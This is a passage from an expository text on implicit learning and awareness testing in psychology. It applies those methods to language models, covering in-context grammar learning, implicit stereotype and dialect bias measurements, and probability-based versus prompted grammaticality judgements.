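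A person who correctly predicts the next light may not know the sequence consciously. In one experiment, some participants said that their fingers were doing the job by themselves. Frank Baeyens, Jan De Houwer and Paul Eelen argued in another commentary that a person is aware of a rule only if she has the impression of knowing it. They wrote that if every successful prediction counts as awareness, the distinction between aware and unaware becomes meaningless. Shanks and St. John respond that without such tests, psychologists would have only verbal reports and could not show that their test of awareness was sensitive enough. Both objections seem right, so we cannot tell from a successful prediction whether the knowledge is conscious.

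Shanks and St. John accept that people often learn things they describe poorly, and dispute only that this proves the learning is unconscious. Their objection matters less if we want to know what people can state. Knowledge that appears in people's predictions but not in their answers to questions is still tacit, whether or not it is conscious.

The criticism applies somewhat less to the sugar factory experiment than to the others. Shanks and St. John suggest that players memorised what to do in particular situations and then struggled with questions about the system's structure. Berry replied that the questions were much like the game and were not about structure. Players read a description of a stretch of play and had to give the next output, or the number of workers that would reach the target. The psychologist William Stanley and his colleagues also asked players to teach the task to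 somebody else, but players could not pass on what they knew until they had practised for 570 trials.

### Null results that add up

Even a well-designed awareness test can mislead when too few people take it. The evidence that people are unaware is usually a null result, meaning their scores did not differ significantly from chance, and small, noisy experiments easily produce null results. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 73 studies of contextual cueing, with 181 analyses of awareness tests. Scores did not differ significantly from chance in 78.5% of the analyses. The other 21.5% were significant, but only about 5% should have been if nobody had been aware of anything.

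Vadillo and colleagues could calculate an effect size, *d*, for 96 of the analyses. This is how far the average score was above chance, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled *d* was 0.31. They then removed every result that was significant on its own. The dozens that remained had all looked like evidence of unawareness, but their pooled *d* was still 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22.

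The median sample had 16 participants. If the true effect is 0.31, an experiment of that size has a power of about 0.21, so it would detect awareness roughly one time in five, which is about how often these experiments did. Each would have needed 84 participants to detect it 80% of the time.

Slight awareness can be hard to detect even when it accompanies a large and reliable gain in speed. Suppose a participant consciously remembers two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guesses about all the others. On average, she will judge seven of the repeated arrangements and six of the 12 new ones to be old. Twenty-four answers are too few to show that difference reliably, whereas the gain in speed is averaged over hundreds of searches.

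Vadillo and colleagues conclude that learning in these experiments was conscious, which goes further than their evidence does. The average could be above chance even if many people in every sample were unaware, and it does not show that awareness produced the gain in speed. The estimate of 0.31 may also be too high, because researchers often left out the relevant statistics when they found no effect. Vadillo and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Most results favoured no awareness, though none did so strongly, while some strongly favoured awareness. Their analyses do show that a result "not significantly above chance" is poor evidence that people were unaware.

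### Choosing the unaware afterwards

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by testing everyone and then analysing only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If these people still perform well, they seem to have learned unconsciously. The reasoning is appealing, but Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why it fails. A score reflects partly what a person knows and partly luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who knew something and were unlucky. They are unlikely to be equally unlucky on the performance test, so on average their performance will be closer to that of the whole group. This is regression to the mean. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from the group's average, the expected performance is

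*z*(performance) = *r* × *z*(awareness),

where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. With a correlation of 0.28, people who are one standard deviation below average in awareness should be only 0.28 standard deviations below average in performance. In the extreme case, an experimenter could toss a coin for each participant and label everyone who gets tails "unaware". The correlation would be zero, and the "unaware" people would perform as well as everybody else.

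Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance both came from the same knowledge, with separate random errors added to each. On average, they were 101 milliseconds faster on the material they had learned. Those who scored at or below chance on the awareness test were still 64 milliseconds faster, although the simulation included no unconscious knowledge.

Testing real people twice reveals the same problem. In a contextual cueing experiment with 40 participants, 14 scored at or below chance when they had to say which quarter of the screen should contain the T. When they took the test again, nine did better and two did worse, and their average rose by eight percentage points. People with no awareness should have stayed at chance. The 14 had also gained more speed than the average participant (116 milliseconds against 81). Regression to the mean alone would not predict this, but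 the difference was not significant. Shanks recommends selecting unaware people with one set of answers, such as the odd-numbered ones, and using another set to check that they are unaware.

Lazarus and McCleary's experiment with nonsense syllables and shocks has the same problem. They also selected the trials on which people failed to name the syllable, and people may have partly seen it on some of those trials. Their conclusion may still be correct, but this selection alone could have produced the result.

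### Attempts at a better test

The process-dissociation procedure tries to separate knowledge that people can control from knowledge they cannot. Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans trained people on a sequence of lights, then asked them to reproduce it, and also to produce anything except that sequence. People who had trained with a 250-millisecond pause before each new light could avoid the sequence when told to, but those who had trained without a pause kept producing parts of it.

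Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012), in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, turned this into a recognition test. Their students learned one sequence in each half of a session. Under the inclusion instructions they had to answer "old" to both sequences, and under the exclusion instructions only to the one from a particular half. If *C* is the probability that controlled memory decides the answer, and *A* the probability that automatic familiarity decides it when control fails, then

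inclusion = *C* + (1 − *C*)*A*

exclusion errors = (1 − *C*)*A*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *C*. If students recognise 70% of the sequences under inclusion and wrongly accept 40% under exclusion, *C* is 0.30 and *A* is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. Mong and colleagues found signs of both processes. The equations assume that the processes are independent and that each is equally strong under both instructions. They also count a student as relying on familiarity if she consciously remembers a sequence but forgets which half it came from, although Mong and colleagues think this is rare.

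Another approach is to test whether people know that they know. Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle distinguished an objective threshold, below which people answer at chance, from a subjective threshold, below which they feel they have no knowledge. Dienes and Berry proposed that implicit knowledge lies between the two, so that people answer better than chance while believing they are guessing. Confidence ratings can reveal such knowledge. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that people could tell which of two very similar pressures on a finger was greater, even on trials where they rated their confidence as zero. Other researchers ask people to bet on their answers, expecting those who know to bet more. But a cautious person may call a faint hunch a guess, or bet little because she hates losing. Picking out the zero-confidence answers afterwards also brings back the problem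 of regression to the mean.

Eyal Reingold and Merikle proposed comparing the sensitivity of the direct and indirect tests. Sascha Meyen and colleagues have made this a requirement for claims about unconscious priming, in which a stimulus affects people's response to a later one. Researchers must show an indirect-task advantage, which means that people's performance carries more information than their answers to direct questions. A significant indirect effect and a nonsignificant direct effect are not enough. Suppose people respond 10 milliseconds faster to repeated displays, and their response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. Someone who guessed from a single response time whether a display was repeated would be right about 52% of the time. People who answered 52% of direct questions correctly would show just as much knowledge, but they would look unaware in a short test.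 The comparison assumes that the direct test is at least as sensitive to conscious knowledge as the indirect one. Luis Jiménez and colleagues used the comparison to study how people learn sequences of lights, and concluded that explicit knowledge could not account for all of the learning.

Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, propose a more powerful statistical test for awareness data, though they developed it for studies of unseen stimuli rather than implicit learning. The usual *t*-test estimates from the sample how much people's scores vary. If everybody is guessing between two options, however, probability theory already gives the answer. For *K* people who each answer *n* questions, with average accuracy *p*, the test statistic is

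*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / (0.5/√(*Kn*)).

If twenty people answer 100 questions each and get 53% right, *z* is about 2.7, which is good evidence that they are not all guessing. The average can still hide aware people if others score well below chance, perhaps because they mixed up the response buttons. Lublinsky and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared test, which detects departures from chance in either direction. They reanalysed 79 published effects from 15 papers. In six cases, only the new test and its Bayesian counterpart indicated awareness, while in three cases they missed awareness that the *t*-test detected. A more powerful test reduces the risk of mistaking weak awareness for none, but it cannot show whether a correct answer came from conscious knowledge.

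### Evidence from amnesia

Defenders of implicit learning complain that critics put the whole burden of proof on them. Berry asked why researchers should assume learning is conscious whenever the evidence is unclear. The clearest evidence for two separate learning systems would be something that affects them in opposite ways. Hayes and Broadbent reported such a result in 1988. When people had to produce random letters or digits while playing a computer game, a change of rule disrupted them more in a version they could describe than in one they couldn't. Without the extra task, the change disrupted them more in the version they couldn't describe. Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found neither effect.

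Studies of amnesic patients provide stronger evidence. Nissen and Bullemer gave their task to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The patients got faster, but they could not report the sequence or even that there had been one. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found in 1992 that amnesic patients judged new strings from an artificial grammar as well as healthy people did, but were very poor at recognising the strings they had studied. Shanks and St. John concede that an insensitive recognition test is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected healthy people's scores too.

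Larry Squire, Stephan Hamann and Knowlton argued in their commentary that separate brain systems support declarative and nondeclarative memory. They cited experiments on rabbits and cats in which researchers cut the connection between the forebrain and the brainstem. The animals could still learn to blink at a signal, and it is hard to see how conscious knowledge of the signal's meaning could have contributed.

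Shanks and St. John reply that forgetting how one learned something is different from being unaware of it. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot remember learning it. An amnesic patient might likewise forget the training session but still consciously expect the next light. Nissen and Bullemer had not asked their patients to predict it. This is a fair reply to the experiments on patients, but it does little to answer the experiments on rabbits.

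Seger suggested giving less weight to consciousness and calling learning implicit if amnesic patients can still do it. Her proposal would avoid many of the problems with awareness tests, but it might not classify all four tasks as implicit. Chun and Elizabeth Phelps reported in 1999 that amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus were impaired at contextual cueing. By Seger's criterion, this impairment counts against calling contextual cueing implicit, even if healthy people can say little about the arrangements they have learned.

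## Psychologists' tests applied to language models

Researchers have given versions of these tests to language models, usually by putting the learning phase in the prompt. The model receives sentences from an invented language, then a test, then questions about the rules. The sentences are still in the prompt when the model answers those questions, which gives it an advantage over Reber's participants, who had to rely on memory.

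### Three invented languages

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated three experiments with two OpenAI models: gpt-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, which writes out some reasoning before it answers.

The first was about plurals. The models read short stories containing nine invented nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber", and then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. In one version of the language, five of the nine nouns took the ending -ka and each of the other four had its own ending. In the other version, only three took -ka. Afterwards, Ma and Xu asked the models how they chose their answers and what patterns they observed.

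| | New nouns given -ka, five regular nouns | New nouns given -ka, three regular nouns | Runs that named -ka as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% | not asked |
| Children | 92% | 17% | not asked |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% | 10 of 15, then 7 of 15 |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% | 0 of 15 in both |

The o3-mini results resemble those of adults, and in the version with three regular nouns, the runs that named -ka tended to use it more. With five regular nouns, gpt-4o often used -ka but never named it alone as the regular ending, which looks like a dissociation. However, some runs named both -ka and -po as regular, which Ma and Xu scored as wrong although it is half right. The model also used -ka for a much smaller share of plurals than the 76% in the stories, so it may not have had much of a rule to report.

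In the second language, a sentence had two phrases, each made of a marker and a content word. For example, the marker "alt" could go before "deech" or "tasp", and "erd" before "hift" or "ghope", but the two markers could not be swapped. The models read 24 sentences and judged whether each of 96 sentences was grammatical. People soon learned that markers come first but struggled to learn which marker goes with which words. Neither model accepted any ungrammatical sentence, but gpt-4o also rejected about 40% of the grammatical ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly all of them.

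When Ma and Xu asked about the rules, gpt-4o distinguished the two kinds of word but never worked out which markers went with which content words, and it could not repair sentences that broke this rule. Yet when judging sentences, it had accepted most of the correct ones and none of the mismatched ones. Ma and Xu do not treat this as a dissociation, and memory for phrases would be a simpler explanation. The version with two markers has only 12 legal phrases, and each occurs about four times in the 24 sentences, so a model could reject every mismatched sentence just by checking whether its phrases had occurred before. In that case, Shanks and St. John's information criterion would require researchers to ask the model whether "alt hift" had occurred, not what the rule is. The failed repairs count slightly against this explanation, because a model that could look up the legal phrases should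 also have been able to use them for repairs.

Direct questions to o3-mini revealed more than its judgements did. In many runs it answered that it had accepted only sentences matching an example, which explains why it rejected almost every sentence. But it could repair nearly all the faulty sentences by going back to the examples.

The third experiment used two artificial grammars like Reber's. The models judged 120 strings of letters and received feedback after each one. Both improved with practice, and both did better on the simpler grammar, as people do. Ma and Xu then asked seven questions about fragments, such as which letters tend to come first or to follow "XT". These are good questions because people often learn fragments in such experiments. The models also answered them better for the simpler grammar, so they could report more about the grammar they judged more accurately. Their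 scores on these questions can't be compared with people's, because people chose from a list of options and the models had to answer freely.

### Applying a rule without a reminder

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 300 short conversations, a third of which test procedural memory. In these, the prompt states an unusual rule, such as *a* Ω *b* = 2*a* + *b*², and gives one to three examples. After 10 to 15 distracting exchanges, it sets a problem that needs the rule.

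Another third of the tests imitate classical conditioning. For example, a software tool fails whenever the user asks the model to "run diagnostics". After some unrelated conversation, the user asks for diagnostics again, and the model should choose another tool or give a warning. The rest of the tests are about priming. The model reads either a vivid passage (about the deep sea, say) or a dry technical one, and later has to invent names for a product. A second model then scores how strongly the names echo the vivid passage.

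The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3% overall, while five doctoral students in computer science all scored 100%. The overall score is an average of all three parts, but the priming part has no correct answers. It measures how much a passage influences later writing, on a scale that stops at 95, so it is unclear what the students' 100% means there. Without priming, DeepSeek-R1 averages 73%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not reflect how current models perform.

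The models did much worse when they had to stop doing something (17.6%) than when they had to adopt a preference (75.0%). They succeeded only 4% of the time on one group of tasks that required them to avoid jargon.

The benchmark from Qin and colleagues, which they describe as measuring unconscious adaptation, tests whether a model can apply a rule without a reminder. That ability is useful in an assistant, but it is not evidence of tacit knowledge, because the procedural conversations include the rule in plain words and it is still in the prompt at the end. A model that correctly answers 22 to "3 Ω 4" could presumably quote the formula too, but the benchmark scores only what the model does.

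The conditioning tasks come closer to testing tacit knowledge, because nobody states the pattern. But the error messages are in the conversation, so a model that picks the faulty tool again might still correctly identify which tool kept failing if asked. It would then have explicit knowledge that it did not act on, which is the reverse of tacit knowledge. Qin and colleagues found some evidence on this when they stored the exact pairing of trigger and failure in an external memory for the model to use. This raised the conditioning score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 36% to 76%, but DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 70%, so its remaining failures probably have some cause other than missing information.

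### Stated and applied attitudes

The gap between direct and indirect tests looks much wider for social stereotypes. Psychologists often study these with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a response key than when "flower" and "unpleasant" do. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test for eight language models by measuring word choices instead of reaction times.

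GPT-4 did well on existing direct tests. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to single out a member of either group, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave it 14 school subjects and told it to write "boy" or "girl" after each. It gave "girl" to five of the seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" to five of the seven in science and mathematics. The score adds these two proportions and subtracts 1:

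bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43,

where 0 is balanced and 1 follows the stereotype completely. With "black" and "white" as the choices, GPT-4 scored 1, pairing all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". On average the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

The models also made biased decisions. When GPT-4 had to assign a Black candidate and a White candidate to a secretarial job and an executive job, it tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. It was less biased when it considered one candidate at a time. In a similar test with medical scenarios, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that 66.4% of valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern, where an unbiased model would average 50%.

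Bai and colleagues found that a one-point rise in GPT-4's word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, with the word pairs before the decision, so the pairs may have influenced it.

GPT-4 rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it picks Ben rather than Julia to lead a workshop on management. These responses are inconsistent, but they do not clearly show a dissociation, because the two tests probe different information. A model can learn from its training text that people associate weddings with women without learning any claim about who manages well. The matching direct question would be whether people commonly make that association, and GPT-4 would presumably answer yes.

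The model may be unable to report that the stereotype affects its own choices. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses, it mostly missed the bias. However, *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairs when asked "Could you be wrong?" Neither result shows whether a model could have described the tendency beforehand, because once the word pairs are in the prompt, a model can recognise the stereotype in them as it would in anyone else's writing.

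In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and one in standard American English. They measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group, but all negative when it contained only the dialect. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English.

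Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. The training seems to have changed what the model says about African Americans much more than how it treats their dialect.

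The gap persists in newer models, though it does not always fall between prompts that name a group and prompts that do not. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5. On average, they were 31 percentage points less likely to call somebody hireable when the same text was in African American English. When the cue was a first name instead, all 19 slightly favoured Black applicants, by an average of three points. An auditor who only swapped names would find no bias against Black applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) used a similar method and found bias in judgements about housing, including against speakers of Nigerian varieties of English.

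In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias was larger when the prompt included both dialect versions of a tweet, which fits what Bai and colleagues found about decisions. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. If training had taught these models to hide prejudice whenever a prompt names the group, naming the dialect should have reduced the bias. Perhaps the training covered the names of racial groups but not dialects.

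Reasoning can also change the result. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave Bai's word test to four families of models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, average bias fell from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI, although the two OpenAI figures came from different models. It hardly changed for Gemini and Llama.

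Apsel and Jones then used words with no social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral, but people usually write about causing damage and restoring health, and the models paired the words accordingly. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model family. This suggests that reasoning reduced the social bias by bringing in values that companies had trained into the models, rather than by making the models rely less on associations in general.

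When asked directly, the models also rated words like these as about equally pleasant, so Apsel and Jones conclude that the models had implicit associations without explicit ones. But the direct comparison used only eight words, four of each kind, and the difference in Claude's ratings had a *p*-value of 0.069, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

### When the subject is a model

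Researchers can avoid this problem with a model more easily than with a person, because they can ask it thousands of questions without tiring it. Suppose a model would correctly answer 55% of all possible two-choice questions about a rule, where guessing would give 50%. To test whether it does better than guessing, an auditor finds the lowest score *c* that a guessing model would reach at most 5% of the time:

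P(*X* ≥ *c*, if accuracy is 0.50) ≤ 0.05,

where *X* is the number of correct answers. The power of the test is the probability that the actual model reaches that score:

power = P(*X* ≥ *c*, if accuracy is 0.55).

With 40 questions, *c* is 26. The model averages 22 and reaches 26 about 13% of the time. With 1,000 questions, *c* is 527, and the model averages 550 and reaches 527 about 93% of the time. An auditor who asked only 40 questions would usually conclude that the model could not report the rule, even though it had some reportable knowledge of it.

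The 1,000 questions all have to be different. Researchers often set a model to choose its most probable token every time, which makes its answers almost identical from run to run. Asking 40 questions 25 times each then gives 1,000 answers but little more information than asking each question once. Ma and Xu used this setting for gpt-4o in the plural experiment, with five runs for each of three orderings of the stories. They treated the 15 runs as 15 participants, but the finding that none of the runs identified -ka may be based on only about three independent observations.

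Researchers can also give two tests to separate copies of a model, whereas a person has to take one test first, which may affect the second. In the plural experiment, gpt-4o's inconsistent answers were already in the conversation when Ma and Xu asked what pattern it had observed. They could instead have copied the conversation at the end of the learning phase, tested gpt-4o on plurals in one copy and asked about the pattern in the other. With an open model, they could also have examined its internals to see whether the same component contributed to both answers.

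A failed direct test is harder to interpret in a language model than in a person, because nobody knows whether a model is aware of anything. Bai and colleagues warn that an indirect measure does not show whether a state is conscious, in models or in people. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) avoids the issue by defining a model's implicit knowledge as whatever a program could work out from the model's probabilities within a fixed amount of computation. An auditor only needs to say whether a model reports a piece of information in a particular format. If o3-mini writes "most plurals end in -ka" in its reasoning, it has reported the rule, even if the user sees only the word it puts in the blank.

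The models in Bai's study refused about 20% of the decision tests but none of the word tests. Törnberg left refusals out of the analysis, which is reasonable for measuring bias in models' answers. In a test of what a model can report, counting refusals as wrong answers would confuse missing knowledge with training not to answer.

### Before calling a gap a dissociation

Suppose an auditor finds that the system trained on haggling forecasts round-number offers but does badly on questions about them. Before she calls this a dissociation, she should check that:

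1. **The forecasts depend on the pattern she has in mind.** They should cluster at round numbers even for products and price ranges that were not in the training records. Otherwise the system may only have memorised common offers.
2. **The questions ask for what the system learned.** If it learned only that certain prices are common, she has to ask about those prices.
3. **The questions give as much help as the task.** If the system makes its forecasts from a product description and the last three offers, the questions should include those too.
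4. **A system that had the knowledge could pass.** She can tell another copy that people favour round numbers and ask it the same questions. If that copy also fails or refuses, the questions cannot show what the original knows. This is a minimum, since repeating a fact from the prompt is easier than reporting one learned in training.
5. **The system fails in several formats.** She should try open questions, multiple choice and recognition of a correct description, each with and without reasoning, and count refusals separately. Her conclusion should name the formats she tried.
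6. **The difference is larger than chance would explain.** She has to compare the two scores directly. If the system gets 51% of 1,000 different two-choice questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 48% and 54%. She can then give another copy the same 1,000 choices as forecasts. If it gets 70% of them right, the gap is far too large to be luck.

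## Comparing what a model predicts with what it answers

Grammar is a convenient subject for comparing a language model's predictions with its answers. A researcher can read off the probabilities the model gives to two sentences, then ask the same model which of them is grammatical. The probabilities are the indirect test here and the question is the direct one. (Papers on language models often use "direct" the other way round, for measurements taken straight from the model's output.)

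### One pair of sentences, two tests

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, and the same sentence with "is" is not. The pair is a fair test of agreement because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and could mislead a model that ignores the subject. A model might give the sentences these log-probabilities, which are invented:

| | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −24.0 | −24.0 |
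| are / is | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| on the table | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Total | −30.6 | −32.5 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so each total is the logarithm of a whole sentence's probability. The totals differ by 1.9, which makes the grammatical sentence about 6.7 times as probable (*e*^1.9). Neither sentence has a probability above about 5 in 100 trillion, so only the comparison is informative.

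Now the researcher asks, "Which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2?" She asks it in both orders, in case the model tends to answer "1" whatever it sees. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.60 when the good sentence comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. The average preference for the good sentence is

½ [log(0.60/0.40) + log(0.30/0.70)] ≈ −0.22.

The negative number means that the model slightly favours the wrong sentence when asked, although it assigns the right one nearly seven times the probability of the wrong one.

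To answer the question, the model has to understand it, compare the sentences and attach the right number to the result. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that has never seen the word "grammatical". That model could know as much about sentence structure as any other and still be unable to answer.

### What the question adds

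Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. They used four tasks, each less like ordinary prediction than the one before: supplying the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging single sentences such as "Every child has studied", and comparing a good sentence with a bad one. For each task, they measured the relevant probabilities and also asked the models a question, worded three ways.

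With few exceptions, models scored at least as well when judged by their probabilities as when asked questions. The two measures agreed less as the task and the wording became less like plain prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails questions about it. They suggest applying Chomsky's distinction between competence (what speakers know) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A model's sentence probabilities would show its competence, and its answers would show its performance.

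The linguist Roni Katzir rejects that distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip when given more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its mistakes reflect its competence. This argument is less convincing now that many models write out their reasoning before answering and do better as a result. Still, the answer "1" and the preference for "are" both come from next-token probabilities, so anyone defending the distinction has to explain why only one of them counts as competence. The best explanation is that answering the question requires abilities unrelated to grammar.

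Developmental psychologists call these task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the probabilities the models assigned with the models' answers to questions. For number patterns and trick problems, they compared how the models did when choosing an answer from a list and when writing one.

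The less demanding format usually gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and the less demanding format revealed the model's abilities earlier.

A simple calculation shows why demands hide more in small models. Let *k* be the share of pairs on which a model's knowledge favours the right sentence, and *h* the share of questions it can handle. If it guesses on the rest, then

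accuracy when asked = *hk* + (1 − *h*) × 0.5.

A small model with *k* = 0.80 and *h* = 0.20 gets 56% of the questions right, while a large one with *k* = 0.90 and *h* = 0.95 gets 88%. A researcher who tested the models only by asking questions would conclude that the large model has much more grammatical knowledge, but most of the improvement comes from handling questions better.

The pattern has exceptions. The gap hardly changed with model size in the Pythia family, and the overall trend for the trick problems was not statistically significant. One of these problems says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly preferred tempting answers even when they only had to choose, so the less demanding format did not help them.

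### Do the models know the grammar?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reached a much harsher verdict by asking models questions. They gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times about each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models answered correctly 57% of the time and often changed their answers when asked again. They said yes to about 75% of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Native speakers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and were more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules.

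*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models now scored at or near 100% on every type of sentence except those with one clause nested inside another, which people also judged no better than chance. People disagreed about some of the other sentences too. For example, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical.

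Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also repeated the questions with the instructions given to people, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but one model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people. With this wording, two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, still answered at about chance even though their probabilities were almost always right.

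In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found sorted only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly. They also question the scoring, which accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer.

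Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why no good cut-off should be expected. On their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how often people want to express its message, as well as on its grammar. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of the message, *ε* the probability of making an error while expressing it, and *K* the number of different errors a speaker could make. Then, approximately,

*P*(good sentence) = *P*(*m*) × (1 − *ε*)

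*P*(bad sentence with one error) = *P*(*m*) × *ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K*.

Dividing the first by the second gives *K*/*ε*, which does not depend on the message. If *ε* is 0.01 and *K* is 10, the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its partner. But a bad sentence whose message is a million times as common would be 1,000 times as probable as the good one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

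Hu, Wilcox and colleagues checked this account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. On the English collections, the models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the sentences were pooled, a random grammatical sentence outranked a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, whichever of five scoring formulas was used. The failure of a single cut-off to separate the two groups is therefore poor evidence against grammatical knowledge, since it would also fail for a model with perfect grammar. But comparing pairs doesn't show that a model can judge a sentence alone, which is what Leivada and colleagues wanted to know.

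The network may contain the information needed for that. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the originals from the copies. On standard test sets, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, as expected if it detects grammar. With the model Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English ranked a grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability.

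### Passing without the rule

The main objection to probability tests is that a model can pass them without having learned the rule they are meant to test. Hu and Levy, and Hu and Frank, took many of their pairs from BLiMP, a collection with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. The pairs were generated from templates, so those for one pattern look much alike. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules that ignore sentence structure, and these chose the right sentence in 84% of BLiMP pairs. On Zorro, a similar collection with a child's vocabulary, such rules scored 94%. One set of Zorro pairs is supposed to test a subtle restriction on forming questions, but choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gets every pair right.

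In BLiMP's pairs on subject–verb agreement, the subject is always the first noun. A model that makes the verb agree with the first noun will get them all right, as well as the example about the keys and the cabinet. In Quine's terms, the grammatical rule fits these choices but need not guide them. "In the cabinets, the key to the drawers is missing" would be a better test, because the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural while the subject is singular.

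The handwritten rules show that a high score does not require grammar, but not that language models use such shortcuts. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could look at the pairs while they wrote a rule for each pattern, whereas a model has to handle all the patterns without being told which one is coming. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous four did badly on the agreement pairs with an intervening noun, and neural networks did much better. The networks must have learned to relate the verb to something before the intervening words, even if they only learned "agree with the first noun". That could still be tacit knowledge, though of a different rule from the grammatical one.

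The same objection applies to questions. If a shortcut picks out the good sentence, a model could also use it to choose "1" or "2".

### Whose probabilities do the answers match?

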